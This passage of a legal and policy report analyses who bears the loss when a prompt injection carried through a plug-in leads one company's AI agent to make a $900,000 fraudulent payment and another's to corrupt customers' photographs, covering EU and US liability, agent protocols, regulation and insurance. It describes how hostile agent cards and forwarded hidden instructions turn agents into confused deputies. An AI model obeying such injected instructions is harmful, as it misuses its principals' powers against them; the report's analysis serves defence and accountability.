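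### Defences that fail, and some that may work

A's best argument in negligence, that a criminal caused the harm, fails here because a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a third party's act contributed to the damage. The preamble's example is someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A cannot reduce the customer's $1,500 by pointing to B's mistakes either. The cap in A's contract with B is irrelevant because no contract can limit liability to the injured person.

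A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. But this defence fails if the defect came from software or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. If P had published a fix and A had failed to install it on the agent, A could not argue that the plug-in had seemed safe on the day of release. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, and a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update that the product's owner declined to install.

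A could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while A controlled the agent. This defence will not help with prompt injection, which has been publicly known for years, because it does not cover known defects that nobody can fix. It might help with an obscure fault in the plug-in, although the attacker found the fault, which suggests that it was discoverable. Finland does not allow this defence.

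A court can reduce the award if the customer was also at fault, for example by ignoring a security update. It is hard to call a customer negligent for not keeping a second copy of their photographs when they were paying a business to store them, though A might argue that anyone who values their photographs keeps one.

The customer could sue several companies, and each one found liable can be made to pay the full $1,500.

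| Possible defendant | What the customer would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A | A's agent was defective, for example because of P's plug-in | Connecting A's message to the damage at C |
| P | The plug-in was defective and P supplied it commercially | P is insolvent |
| Maker of B's agent, which may be B | The agent was unsafe because it forwarded hostile text | Disagreement over how much resistance the public can expect |
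| Maker of C's agent, which may be C | The agent was unsafe because it damaged stored photographs | The same disagreement, and C's claim that it sold a service |
| Supplier of a language model | The model was defective and made an agent defective | Showing that the model itself was unsafe |

If A is based outside the EU, the customer can also sue the company that imported the agent or A's authorised representative in the EU. The customer has three years to start proceedings from the date they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and whom to sue.

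A is the best company to sue, because a security hole is a more familiar defect than an agent obeying instructions. But a lawsuit over $1,500 could easily cost more than the customer recovers, even with the presumptions. The customer would do better to complain first to B, which sold the photo gifts, or to join a representative action if the attack damaged thousands of people's photographs.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

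The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier for both businesses and private persons. Its main tools were disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and a presumption linking a defendant's fault to what the AI did.

C lost more from the withdrawal than the customer did, but perhaps not much. C would still have had to prove that A was careless. A parcel-tracking agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so C would not have had the right to disclosure, and the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

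Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal revived. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for new AI liability rules in an October 2026 debate, while the centre-right rapporteur Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The new product rules already treat software this way when it injures a private person. Her case is stronger on testing and development, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service.

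In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another supporter, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, about how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain. A new proposal would help companies in C's position most if it covered business losses and gave claimants access to logs for ordinary agents as well as high-risk ones.

### Defective design and missing warnings in the United States

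American product liability is mostly state law. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads, Courts Reimagine Product Liability for the Digital Age* sorts claims into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle from a good batch. Copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about software usually concern its design or its warnings.

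In many states, a claimant proves a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. Some states also ask, or ask instead, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. An obvious alternative that C could propose is an agent restricted to short, fixed messages. C would make almost the same argument in negligence, so bringing the claim in strict liability gives C only a limited advantage. It does shift attention from what A's managers knew to the agent itself.

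A claimant alleging failure to warn must show that the manufacturer should have disclosed a danger and that a warning would have changed the outcome. B could argue that it would have required approval for large payments if A had warned it about hidden instructions. A would reply that the risk of such prompt injection was already well known. C never dealt with A, and A might have met any duty to warn C by warning B.

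The biggest difference from Europe is that a company can bring a product claim in the United States. C can generally do so if A's agent damaged its property, even though C never bought or used the agent. This again raises the dispute over whether corrupted data and software count as property. B has little chance because the economic loss rule usually bars product claims for purely financial loss, as it does negligence claims. The customer could also sue but would face the same dispute about data, which the EU directive has settled in the customer's favour.

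### Whether software is a product

American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher, but suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm for estimating how likely defendants were to reoffend was not a product under New Jersey's statute.

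The best-known ruling on an AI system is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on chatbots in the Character.AI app, took his own life. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product claims continue. The court treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about its ideas or expressions, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*. The company had argued that software is not a tangible good. The court answered that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

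Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) groups *Garcia* with litigation over social media addiction, in which a court had examined how particular features worked instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product. Tech Policy Press describes courts as increasingly willing to allow product claims against social media platforms, rideshare apps and chatbots. But the court in *Garcia* decided only that the claims could continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the court's reasoning.

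A would probably argue that the text that harmed C is much closer to a mushroom encyclopedia than to a faulty machine. Under *Garcia*, C has a good reply, which is that the text could do damage only because A's agent could send it and had a vulnerable plug-in, and both are matters of design. C's case is arguably simpler than Garcia's because a machine executed the message as a command, so nobody needs to judge the ideas in it.

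### Components and agents that choose other agents

Under the component parts doctrine, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker of a sound component is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. For example, the company that assembles a machine is responsible for the finished product, and a supplier of ordinary steel bolts is not responsible for a bad machine merely because it contains them.

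Garcia used this doctrine against Google, alleging that it had given Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure and helped build its language model into the app. The court found that the allegations supported her theory that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google disagreed with the ruling and denied creating, designing or managing the app. A model supplier that merely sold A access through a standard account would have a much better defence. P would not have that defence, because its plug-in was itself faulty.

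Srinivasan argues that the doctrine assumes fixed components that somebody chose in advance, whereas AI agents often choose other agents while they work. If a coordinating agent picks specialists from several companies, a court would have to decide whether the agent's developer "assembled" a product despite never specifying its parts. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* more optimistically treats the ruling as a sign that existing law can handle AI harms without new doctrines. But people put Google's model in the app, so *Garcia* does not test Srinivasan's point.

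Suppose that company D's printing agent, which B's purchasing agent picked from a directory, deletes customers' photographs. Two claims are possible, and neither requires a court to treat anyone as an assembler. If D's agent was defective, its maker can be liable regardless of who chose it or when. If D's agent was not defective but was unsuitable, a victim could claim that the purchasing agent was badly designed because it accepted any agent it found. The method of choosing is part of the purchasing agent's design, even if the particular choice is not.

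Courts have also ruled on parts that a manufacturer never supplied. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had delivered equipment to the US Navy that needed asbestos insulation, which the Navy added later. The Supreme Court held that, under maritime law, a manufacturer must warn about a part that its product requires if it has reason to know that the combination is dangerous and that users will not realise it. California's Supreme Court had taken a narrower view in a similar case in 2012. A purchasing agent does not require D's agent in particular, so courts would have to extend even the broader rule somewhat to cover this situation.

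Srinivasan's objection is strongest where each agent was reasonably safe alone and the method of choosing them was sensible, but the combination still caused harm. In that case, there may be no defective product. She suggests that legislators could presume the coordinating agent's developer primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would give victims an obvious defendant and encourage developers to restrict which agents their coordinating agents can use. It would be unfair if the developer could not recover compensation from a careless developer of a specialist agent, and it would not help in the report's running example, where people had arranged all the connections.

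The EU directive addresses this situation more directly, but it is not generous to claimants. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands, so support for A2A would not by itself make D's agent a component of B's. The customer would have to sue D, or show that B's agent was unsafe because of the other agents it could foreseeably interact with. A court might still find consent if the manufacturer had designed its agent to recruit other agents without asking anyone.

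### American bills

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer that substantially modified a system could also be liable. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI, provided the developers publish certain technical information.

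Some state legislators have proposed going further. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. This would suit C better than a consumer rule, because C never used A's agent, but it would apply to A only if A counted as a developer. As of early December 2026, none of these bills was known to have been enacted. Lawmakers proposed more AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn, while public concern about the technology's safety grew, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*.

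## What agent protocols, standards and regulations require of each company

Protocol specifications, voluntary standards and regulations can help a court decide what a company in A's position should have done, and therefore whether A was careless or its agent was defective. A few regulations also let victims sue over a breach. Most leave enforcement to a regulator, and an injured company can use the breach only as evidence in a claim it has on other grounds.

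### How an agent proves who it is

In protocol specifications, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a step that developers can skip only for a good reason, and "may" marks an option. The table shows how version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* words the main security steps.

| Security step | Wording |
|---|---|
| Encrypt all traffic between agents in live use | Must |
| Authenticate every incoming request | Must |
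| Check on every operation what the caller is allowed to do | Must |
| Validate all input parameters | Must |
| Check the certificate of the server that one's agent contacts | Should |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting an agent card | Should |
| Log security events and keep an audit trail of sensitive operations | Should |
| Sign one's own agent card | May |

These words define what it means to follow A2A. They are not law, so a company that skips a "must" does not owe compensation for that alone. But C could show a court the list and ask why B skipped a step the protocol's designers considered essential. Skipping a "should" is weaker evidence against B, although B might still have to explain why it did so.

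An agent that receives requests must publish an agent card, but the agent that sends them does not need one. The sender identifies itself by attaching a credential, such as an access token, to every request. It obtains this credential beforehand, outside A2A. If A's agent contacted B's first, B's evidence of who called is whatever credential A's agent presented.

To sign a card, a company puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that the same card always produces the same bytes. It signs the result with a secret key, then adds the signature and an identifier for the key to the card, sometimes with a web address where others can download the matching public key. Another company's software rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the card, for example by replacing the address where tasks should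 be sent.

An impostor can get around this by writing a false card, signing it with its own key and linking to that key. The signature is then valid but proves only that the impostor signed the card, so Ghumare advises companies to decide separately whether they trust the organisation behind the key. He also warns that a card's descriptions and example prompts go straight into the reading agent's language model, so a hostile card can carry a prompt injection before the two agents exchange any messages.

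MCP relies even more on tokens. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the version released in July, the software on each side should identify itself by name and version number every time it sends something, but any program could copy those details. Proof of identity comes from OAuth, a common standard that gives software limited access tokens so that it does not need a user's password. Authorisation was optional in the November 2025 version of MCP, and the July list of changes does not make it compulsory. A company can therefore follow MCP and still run a server that checks nobody's identity.

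These checks would not have stopped the attack in the running case, but they would help B prove afterwards that the message came from A's agent.

### What the protocols leave to the companies

A2A requires B to check what A's agent is allowed to do, but B writes the rules. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project on connecting agents, explains that an agent must pass this check before B answers its request to read or cancel a task, so that the reply cannot reveal whether somebody else's task exists. B could fully meet A2A's requirement by confirming that A's agent may send messages about deliveries. A2A does not require B to stop a delivery message from triggering a payment.

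C might get more help from the technical registration of A2A's message format, which says implementations "MUST sanitize user-provided content to prevent injection attacks". C could argue that B broke this rule when its agent obeyed and forwarded the hidden instructions. B would answer that the rule refers to older, preventable attacks such as SQL injection, not to prompt injection. B might add that the content came from another company's agent, not from a user. That last point is weak if A's agent started the exchange, because A2A labels the sender's messages with the role "user". B probably has the better reading overall, but would still find the rule's wording awkward to explain to a judge.

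The protocols are stricter about passing on permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for its own use and forbids it from passing tokens it receives to other services. If P's plug-in runs as an MCP server, this rule should stop an attacker who controls the plug-in from using A's token elsewhere. A2A only recommends that credentials an agent needs during a task reach it directly, because every agent along the way could read a credential sent inside the messages.

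Neither rule covers what happened to B. B's agent used its own genuine permission to pay, so no token passed from A to B. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate powers that someone tricks into using them on the wrong person's behalf. The MCP rules deal with confused deputies that misuse tokens, but a persuasive message can trick an agent without a token.

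A2A also lets an agent pause a task when it needs a credential or a person's consent. The agent can send the request back to the agent that assigned the task, which can pass it further back. If A's agent had assigned the task, B's agent would have asked the attacker to approve the payment. To avoid this, B would have to send such requests to its own staff, which A2A allows. Ghumare notes that pausing a task does not itself authorise anything, and that a credential obtained during one pause should not be assumed to cover later messages.

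The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification sets a broader principle that an application must get its user's explicit consent before using any tool. A might say that it consented once, when it connected P's plug-in. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce its consent and safety principles itself, so whoever builds the software must do so. The July release may have added to that work. According to SecurityWeek, the internet security company Akamai believes that developers and operators of MCP servers are increasingly responsible for decisions the protocol used to enforce, and that mistakes could let one customer reach another's data.

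A company that has not yet moved to the July version is not necessarily careless, because Model Context Protocol (2026) promises that features marked for removal will keep working for at least twelve months. But A could not easily excuse poor token handling by calling the rules new, because *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the release's six authorisation changes as applications of practices that companies have used with OAuth for years.

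Neither specification assigns liability for a loss. The A2A text includes an instruction to comply with data protection law, which companies would have to do anyway. The protocols' open-source licences protect only the people who wrote the software.

### Who governs the protocols

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with founding contributions, including MCP, from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation, which moved it to the new foundation in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

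The Agentic AI Foundation stresses that A2A's backers include direct competitors and that none of them controls it. That makes the specification better evidence of accepted practice than one company's manual. But the foundation only maintains the technical standard and does not police those who use it. Ghumare describes tools that test whether an agent handles A2A messages correctly, but an agent that passes those tests could still send money to a fraudster.

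### Payment mandates and card programmes

For payments, companies have gone further and built signed records of what a person allowed an agent to do. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Two agents can discuss products and prices over A2A, and AP2 then handles payment authorization. It relies mainly on mandates, which are digitally signed statements that others can verify.

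In the version Google first published, a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate for exact items at an exact price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate with conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200 in total. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved.

The card networks Visa and Mastercard have their own programmes, which identify shopping agents and help to show that a cardholder agreed to let the agent buy. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its web requests so that a shop can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them tokens that replace the card number.

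None of these systems by itself changes who bears a loss. A signature is evidence, and the law or a network's contracts determine its consequences. Under existing card network rules, when a shopper confirms an online purchase with the bank that issued the card, the cost of fraud generally moves from the shop to that bank. A network could attach a similar consequence to a valid mandate, but only by writing it into its rules.

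A mandate could make a real difference to B, even though a business would probably have sent $900,000 by bank transfer rather than by card. Under US rules on business transfers, a customer normally bears the loss from a payment it authorised. If the customer did not authorise the payment, the bank can still charge it by showing that the bank acted in good faith, followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed, and complied with any written limits from the customer. Suppose B had given its bank a mandate that let the agent pay only listed suppliers, and no more than $5,000 at a time. B could argue that it never authorised the payment to the fraudster, and a bank that ignored the limit would probably have to refund it.

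The same record would count against B if the mandate was too broad. A signed instruction to "pay suppliers as needed" would prove that B had given its agent the power the agent misused.

Nothing similar exists for harm that doesn't involve payments. B and C could use signed approvals for deleting files or changing settings, and A2A's pause for approval gives them a place to ask for one, but they lack a network whose members have all accepted the same rules about who pays. Such rules are also easier to write for payments, because the loss is a known sum that two banks have recorded, while C's $600,000 repair bill has not been agreed and cannot be reversed.

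### Voluntary standards from NIST, Singapore and AIUC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Srinivasan reports that agent identity is one of the initiative's main research priorities, and that a NIST concept paper discusses how to adapt existing identity standards to systems of several agents. A concept paper invites comments but does not impose requirements. Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that companies' own controls depend on.

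Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, advises companies to limit which tools and data an agent can access, to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to settle responsibilities with the other companies involved. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It is meant to prevent mistakes like B's failure to have anyone approve a $900,000 payment. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

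AIUC-1 is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents. A company seeking a certificate has an outside auditor examine its controls and has testers try to make its agent misbehave. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. It is voluntary too, but a customer or an insurer can insist on it. The startup gains if more companies want certificates, so there is reason to check what the tests covered before relying on a certificate. A certificate for A's agent would also provide little evidence about whether B had given its agent too much power.

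C cannot sue A merely for ignoring any of these documents, but it can use them as evidence of what reasonable care required. Specific advice is more useful for this purpose. B would find it hard to justify ignoring a framework that recommends human approval for irreversible actions, but one that only encourages "responsible use" would be almost useless in court. A and B can rely on the same documents in their defence, though following common practice does not guarantee success, as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* found.

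Ohio gives voluntary standards a stronger legal effect. A company there has a defence to some tort claims over breaches of personal information if its security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This defence would not help A against a claim for the cost of repairing C's systems.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its most demanding rules would not apply to any agent in the running case. The Act divides companies mainly into providers, which develop an AI system and market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Company A is a provider, while Company B is a deployer and also a provider if it built its purchasing agent itself.

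Most of their duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and also treats safety components of some regulated products as high-risk. Tracking parcels and buying photo paper are not on the list. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

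If B instead ran an agent that screened job applicants, and those duties were in force, the provider would have to design the agent to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour. B, as deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the agent and keep its logs for at least six months.

The provider would also need a written agreement with any company that supplied a tool, service or component for the agent. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act, but it doesn't have to specify who pays if the component fails. Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so a volunteer in P's position could decline to sign.

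Like the American component parts doctrine, this rule is hard to apply when an agent finds another company's service during a task. The service may still count as "used" in the high-risk system, but the companies have had no time to negotiate an agreement.

Most of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to a regulator, but the AI Act does not give victims a right to damages. National law may fill part of that gap. In Germany, a victim can claim for the breach of a statute meant to protect those in its position, even if the loss is purely financial. That could help C avoid the argument over whether corrupted data is property. However, lawyers disagree about which parts of the Act qualify, and the claim would work only if the relevant duties covered an agent involved in the harm.

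### The Cyber Resilience Act

A security fault in a plug-in fits more naturally under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send fuller details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The manufacturer must also tell affected users what happened and how they can protect themselves.

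Whether A has these duties depends on how it supplies its agent. The Act covers software that customers install, along with any remote processing the software needs, but generally not a stand-alone online service. If A's agent runs only on A's servers, the Act may not apply to A, even though it covers P's downloadable plug-in. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

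From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to take care when they build other people's components into their products, and deal with flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A would then have a clear legal duty to check P's plug-in. At present, C has to argue under general negligence law that A should have checked it.

Breaching the Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, although small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act does not create a claim for damages, and reporting a flaw does not in itself increase a company's liability. As with the AI Act, German law might let a victim sue over some breaches, but that is unsettled.

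The warnings may be more useful to B and C than the fines. If A ignored such a warning from P, B could use that to challenge A's liability cap and to prove negligence. If P knew and warned nobody, P looks more at fault and A less, which does little to help claimants because P is insolvent.

### Data-protection duties

Of the regimes discussed here, only data-protection law expressly gives victims a right to compensation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. B is the controller of the customers' photographs, and C is most likely its processor. A handles names and delivery addresses but never had the photographs.

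B may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and it needs a written contract with each one. Both B and C must protect the photographs to a degree that suits the risk. Corrupting personal data counts as a breach even if nobody steals the data, so C has to tell B about it without undue delay. B must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

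These rules also limit how freely agents can choose partners. If B's agent picked company D from a directory and sent it customers' photographs, B would probably break the GDPR before D printed anything. The agent might be able to accept a contract electronically, but B would still have to show that it had checked D's security, and a signed agent card would not be enough to show this.

Anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller or processor responsible. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered such a claim after hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax authority. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the controller must prove that its security was appropriate, and it cannot escape liability merely because criminals caused the damage.

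That ruling would help the customer who spent $1,500 recovering photographs. B would have to justify letting its agent forward a delivery company's text to the firm that stored the photographs. The customer would not have to show that any agent was defective. C could avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible, which fits the assumption that it bears none of the fault. A claim against A would probably fail because A did not handle the photographs.

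B and C are unlikely to recover their own losses this way, because the GDPR protects individuals and their data. C could still cite B's GDPR breach as evidence that B was careless, or claim breach of contract if B had promised to follow data-protection law. A regulator can separately fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for poor security or for using a processor without a proper contract.

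### Duties of A, B, C and P

The table assumes that EU law applies, that A and P both supply installable software commercially, and that A's agent reaches the plug-in over MCP. None of the agents is high-risk under the AI Act.

| Company | Main protocol requirements | Main duties under EU law | What a breach means for the injured parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Encrypt A2A traffic and identify its agent with valid credentials; store tokens securely; obtain consent before using a tool | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents, and warn users; check components such as P's plug-in from December 2027; protect delivery data | B and C can use it as evidence in negligence; regulators can fine A |
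| B | Authenticate A's agent, check what it may do and validate its input | Choose secure processors and have contracts with them; protect the photographs; report a data breach within 72 hours | The customer can claim compensation from B; C can use it as evidence; regulators can fine B |
| C | Make the same checks on B's agent | Protect the photographs; tell B about a data breach without undue delay | The customer can claim compensation unless C proves it was not responsible; regulators can fine C |
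| P | Accept only tokens issued for its plug-in and never pass them on | Report exploited flaws and warn users; fix flaws throughout the support period from December 2027 | A, B and C can use it as evidence, but P is insolvent |

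## Dividing the loss and finding who can pay

Once a court has found A, B and P at fault, it has to decide how much each owes. P is 20% at fault but insolvent, so someone else must bear its share. B and C also need to know whether the companies that owe them money can pay, which often depends on insurance.

### How courts set percentage shares

In most US states a jury decides each party's percentage share and writes it on a verdict form, while in England a judge decides the shares. Neither has a formula to follow. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, another summary of US law from the American Law Institute, tells courts to consider how risky each party's conduct was, how aware the party was of the risk, and how strongly the conduct contributed to the harm. English judges consider much the same factors.

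Replaying the agents can help prove that A's message caused B's payment, but it cannot show how badly A behaved compared with B and P, so it cannot supply these percentages.

A court might also set different shares for different losses. B's lack of payment approvals, for example, contributed only to its own $900,000 loss. The running case uses the same percentages for both losses, so B probably fares better on its own claim than it would in a real court.

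Dividing the loss among more companies can increase the chance that one of them cannot pay its share. Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. Nobody in the running case blames a model supplier. If a court found one responsible, the supplier might be the only party with enough money to pay everyone.

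### Joint, several and mixed rules

Many American states once made each party at fault liable for the whole loss, but later passed laws limiting that rule, particularly in the 1980s. The table shows how much of its $600,000 loss C could collect from A, which is 50% at fault.

| Rule | Examples | Most that C can collect from A |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Maryland, Massachusetts, England, Germany, France | $600,000 |
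| Several liability | Arizona, Georgia | $300,000 |
| Joint and several only for a party more than 50% at fault | Texas | $300,000 |
| Joint and several for financial losses if a party is at least 50% at fault | Iowa | $600,000 |
| Joint and several for financial losses, several for losses such as pain and suffering | California | $600,000 |

Texas and Iowa have similar rules, but because A's share is exactly 50%, C could collect twice as much in Iowa. If a Texas jury put A's share at 51%, C could collect everything there too. Lawyers in such states may spend a lot of money arguing over one percentage point. Some of the statutes cover only injury and property damage, which again raises the question of whether corrupted data is property.

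### C's claim for $600,000

Under joint and several liability, C can sue A and collect all $600,000. A then has a contribution claim against B. Because P is insolvent, A and B divide its 20% share, $120,000, in the ratio of their own shares, 50 to 30. A takes on $75,000 and B $45,000. In the end, A bears $375,000 and B reimburses it for the other $225,000. A can also file a claim in P's insolvency proceedings, but it will probably get little or nothing.

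The German and French civil codes expressly divide an insolvent party's share among the others. A few American states ignore degrees of fault when they calculate contribution. In North Carolina, for example, A and B would each bear $300,000.

Under several liability, A pays $300,000, B pays $180,000, and C is left $120,000 short. Neither A nor B has a contribution claim.

Leaving C short seems unfair, because C did nothing wrong and had no say in A's choice of plug-in. But making B pay $45,000 for a fault in software it may not have known existed is also harsh. It might be fairer for A alone to absorb P's share, since A connected the plug-in to its agent. A would then bear $420,000 and B $180,000. An English court could reach that result, because under the contribution statute there it must order whatever is just and equitable given each party's responsibility.

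C's choice of defendant can matter even though A and B are supposed to divide the loss between themselves afterwards. If C collects the $600,000 from B, B can claim a contribution of $375,000 from A. A may argue that the cap in their contract limits this to $200,000, which would leave B bearing $400,000, with nothing left under the cap for B's own loss. In England, this argument works only if the contract expressly restricts contribution.

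An early settlement can also change how much each company pays. Suppose C sues in California and settles with B for $150,000. If the court finds that the settlement was made in good faith, which requires a sum roughly in line with B's likely share, A cannot claim contribution from B. The settlement reduces A's liability by $150,000, to $450,000, but A still pays $75,000 more than if B had stayed in the case.

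The customer's $1,500 loss would be divided in the same way. If A and B were both liable in Germany and the court used the same percentages, A would bear $937.50 and B $562.50. The new EU product liability directive lets a small software company agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement for a defective component. A may have signed such an agreement with P, though it makes little difference while P is insolvent.

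### Whether the attacker gets a share

The assumed percentages include no share of fault for the attacker, but some American courts would allow one. Texas lets a defendant name an unknown criminal as a responsible party, and the jury can then assign that person a percentage. In *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012), Georgia's Supreme Court held that a jury could divide fault between a hotel and the criminals who attacked a guest. Florida's Supreme Court held the opposite in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a gunman had shot a shopper in a store's car park. The companies that had failed to provide security could not reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to him.

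In a state with several liability, this question could matter more to C than P's insolvency. Suppose a Georgia jury assigned 60% of the fault to the attacker and divided the rest in the original proportions, with 20% to A, 12% to B and 8% to P. C would collect $120,000 from A and $72,000 from B and lose the other $408,000.

The Florida approach is better for this kind of case. A should not owe less because the intruder it failed to keep out behaved worse than A did. The *Restatement* takes largely the same approach, making a party that failed to guard against a specific deliberate wrong liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Under ordinary joint and several liability, C can collect the whole loss from A regardless of the attacker's share.

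### B's claim for $900,000

B's negligence claim is worth pursuing only if the contract cap fails. A court would first deduct B's own 30% share, or $270,000, leaving $630,000. B recovers all of that if A is also liable for P's share, or $450,000 if A pays only its own.

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model statute that few states have adopted, offers a compromise. It spreads an uncollectible share among everyone at fault, including the claimant. A would pay $112,500 of P's $180,000 share of B's loss, and B would absorb the remaining $67,500. B would then recover $562,500. Leaving part of P's share with the claimant is easier to justify here than in C's claim, because B was at fault and C was not.

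The next table shows what happens if A's and B's shares are reversed and P's stays at 20%.

| Claim and rule | A 50%, B 30% | A 30%, B 50% |
|---|---|---|
| C's claim, joint and several liability | A bears $375,000, B $225,000 | A bears $225,000, B $375,000 |
| C's claim, several liability | A pays $300,000, B $180,000; C is $120,000 short | A pays $180,000, B $300,000; C is $120,000 short |
| B's claim, A also answers for P's share | B recovers $630,000 | B recovers $450,000 |
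| B's claim, A and B divide P's share | B recovers $562,500 | B recovers $337,500 |
| B's claim, A pays only its own share | B recovers $450,000 | B recovers $270,000 |

C recovers the same total either way, so it has little reason to argue about whether A or B behaved worse, except in a state such as Iowa, where a fault threshold determines which of them C can pursue for the whole sum. The reversal costs B at least $180,000 on its own claim and up to another $150,000 on C's.

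The reversal could even make B lose its whole claim. Many states bar a claimant whose share of the fault is too large. Georgia bars a claimant who is 50% at fault, while Texas does so only above 50%. Wisconsin compares the claimant with each defendant separately, so if B were 50% at fault and A 30%, B could recover nothing from A.

### Which insurance policies might respond

Insurance does not change anyone's legal share of the loss, but it can pay a victim before the companies resolve their dispute, and it can fund the share of a company that could not otherwise pay. The table lists the main policies a business is likely to have.

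| Policy | What it usually covers | Relevance to the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The policyholder's costs after an attack, including investigation, repairs and lost income, and often claims by others | C's $600,000 repairs; possibly C's claims against A and B |
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Claims that a service or technology product failed and cost someone money | B's and C's claims against A |
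| General liability | Injury to people and damage to tangible property | Probably little, because standard US policies say electronic data is not tangible property |
| Crime | Theft and some kinds of fraud | B's $900,000 payment |

C's cyber policy is probably the quickest source of money, because C would not have to prove that A or B was careless. C would still bear its deductible and any loss above the policy's limit. After paying C, the insurer could take over C's claims against A and B.

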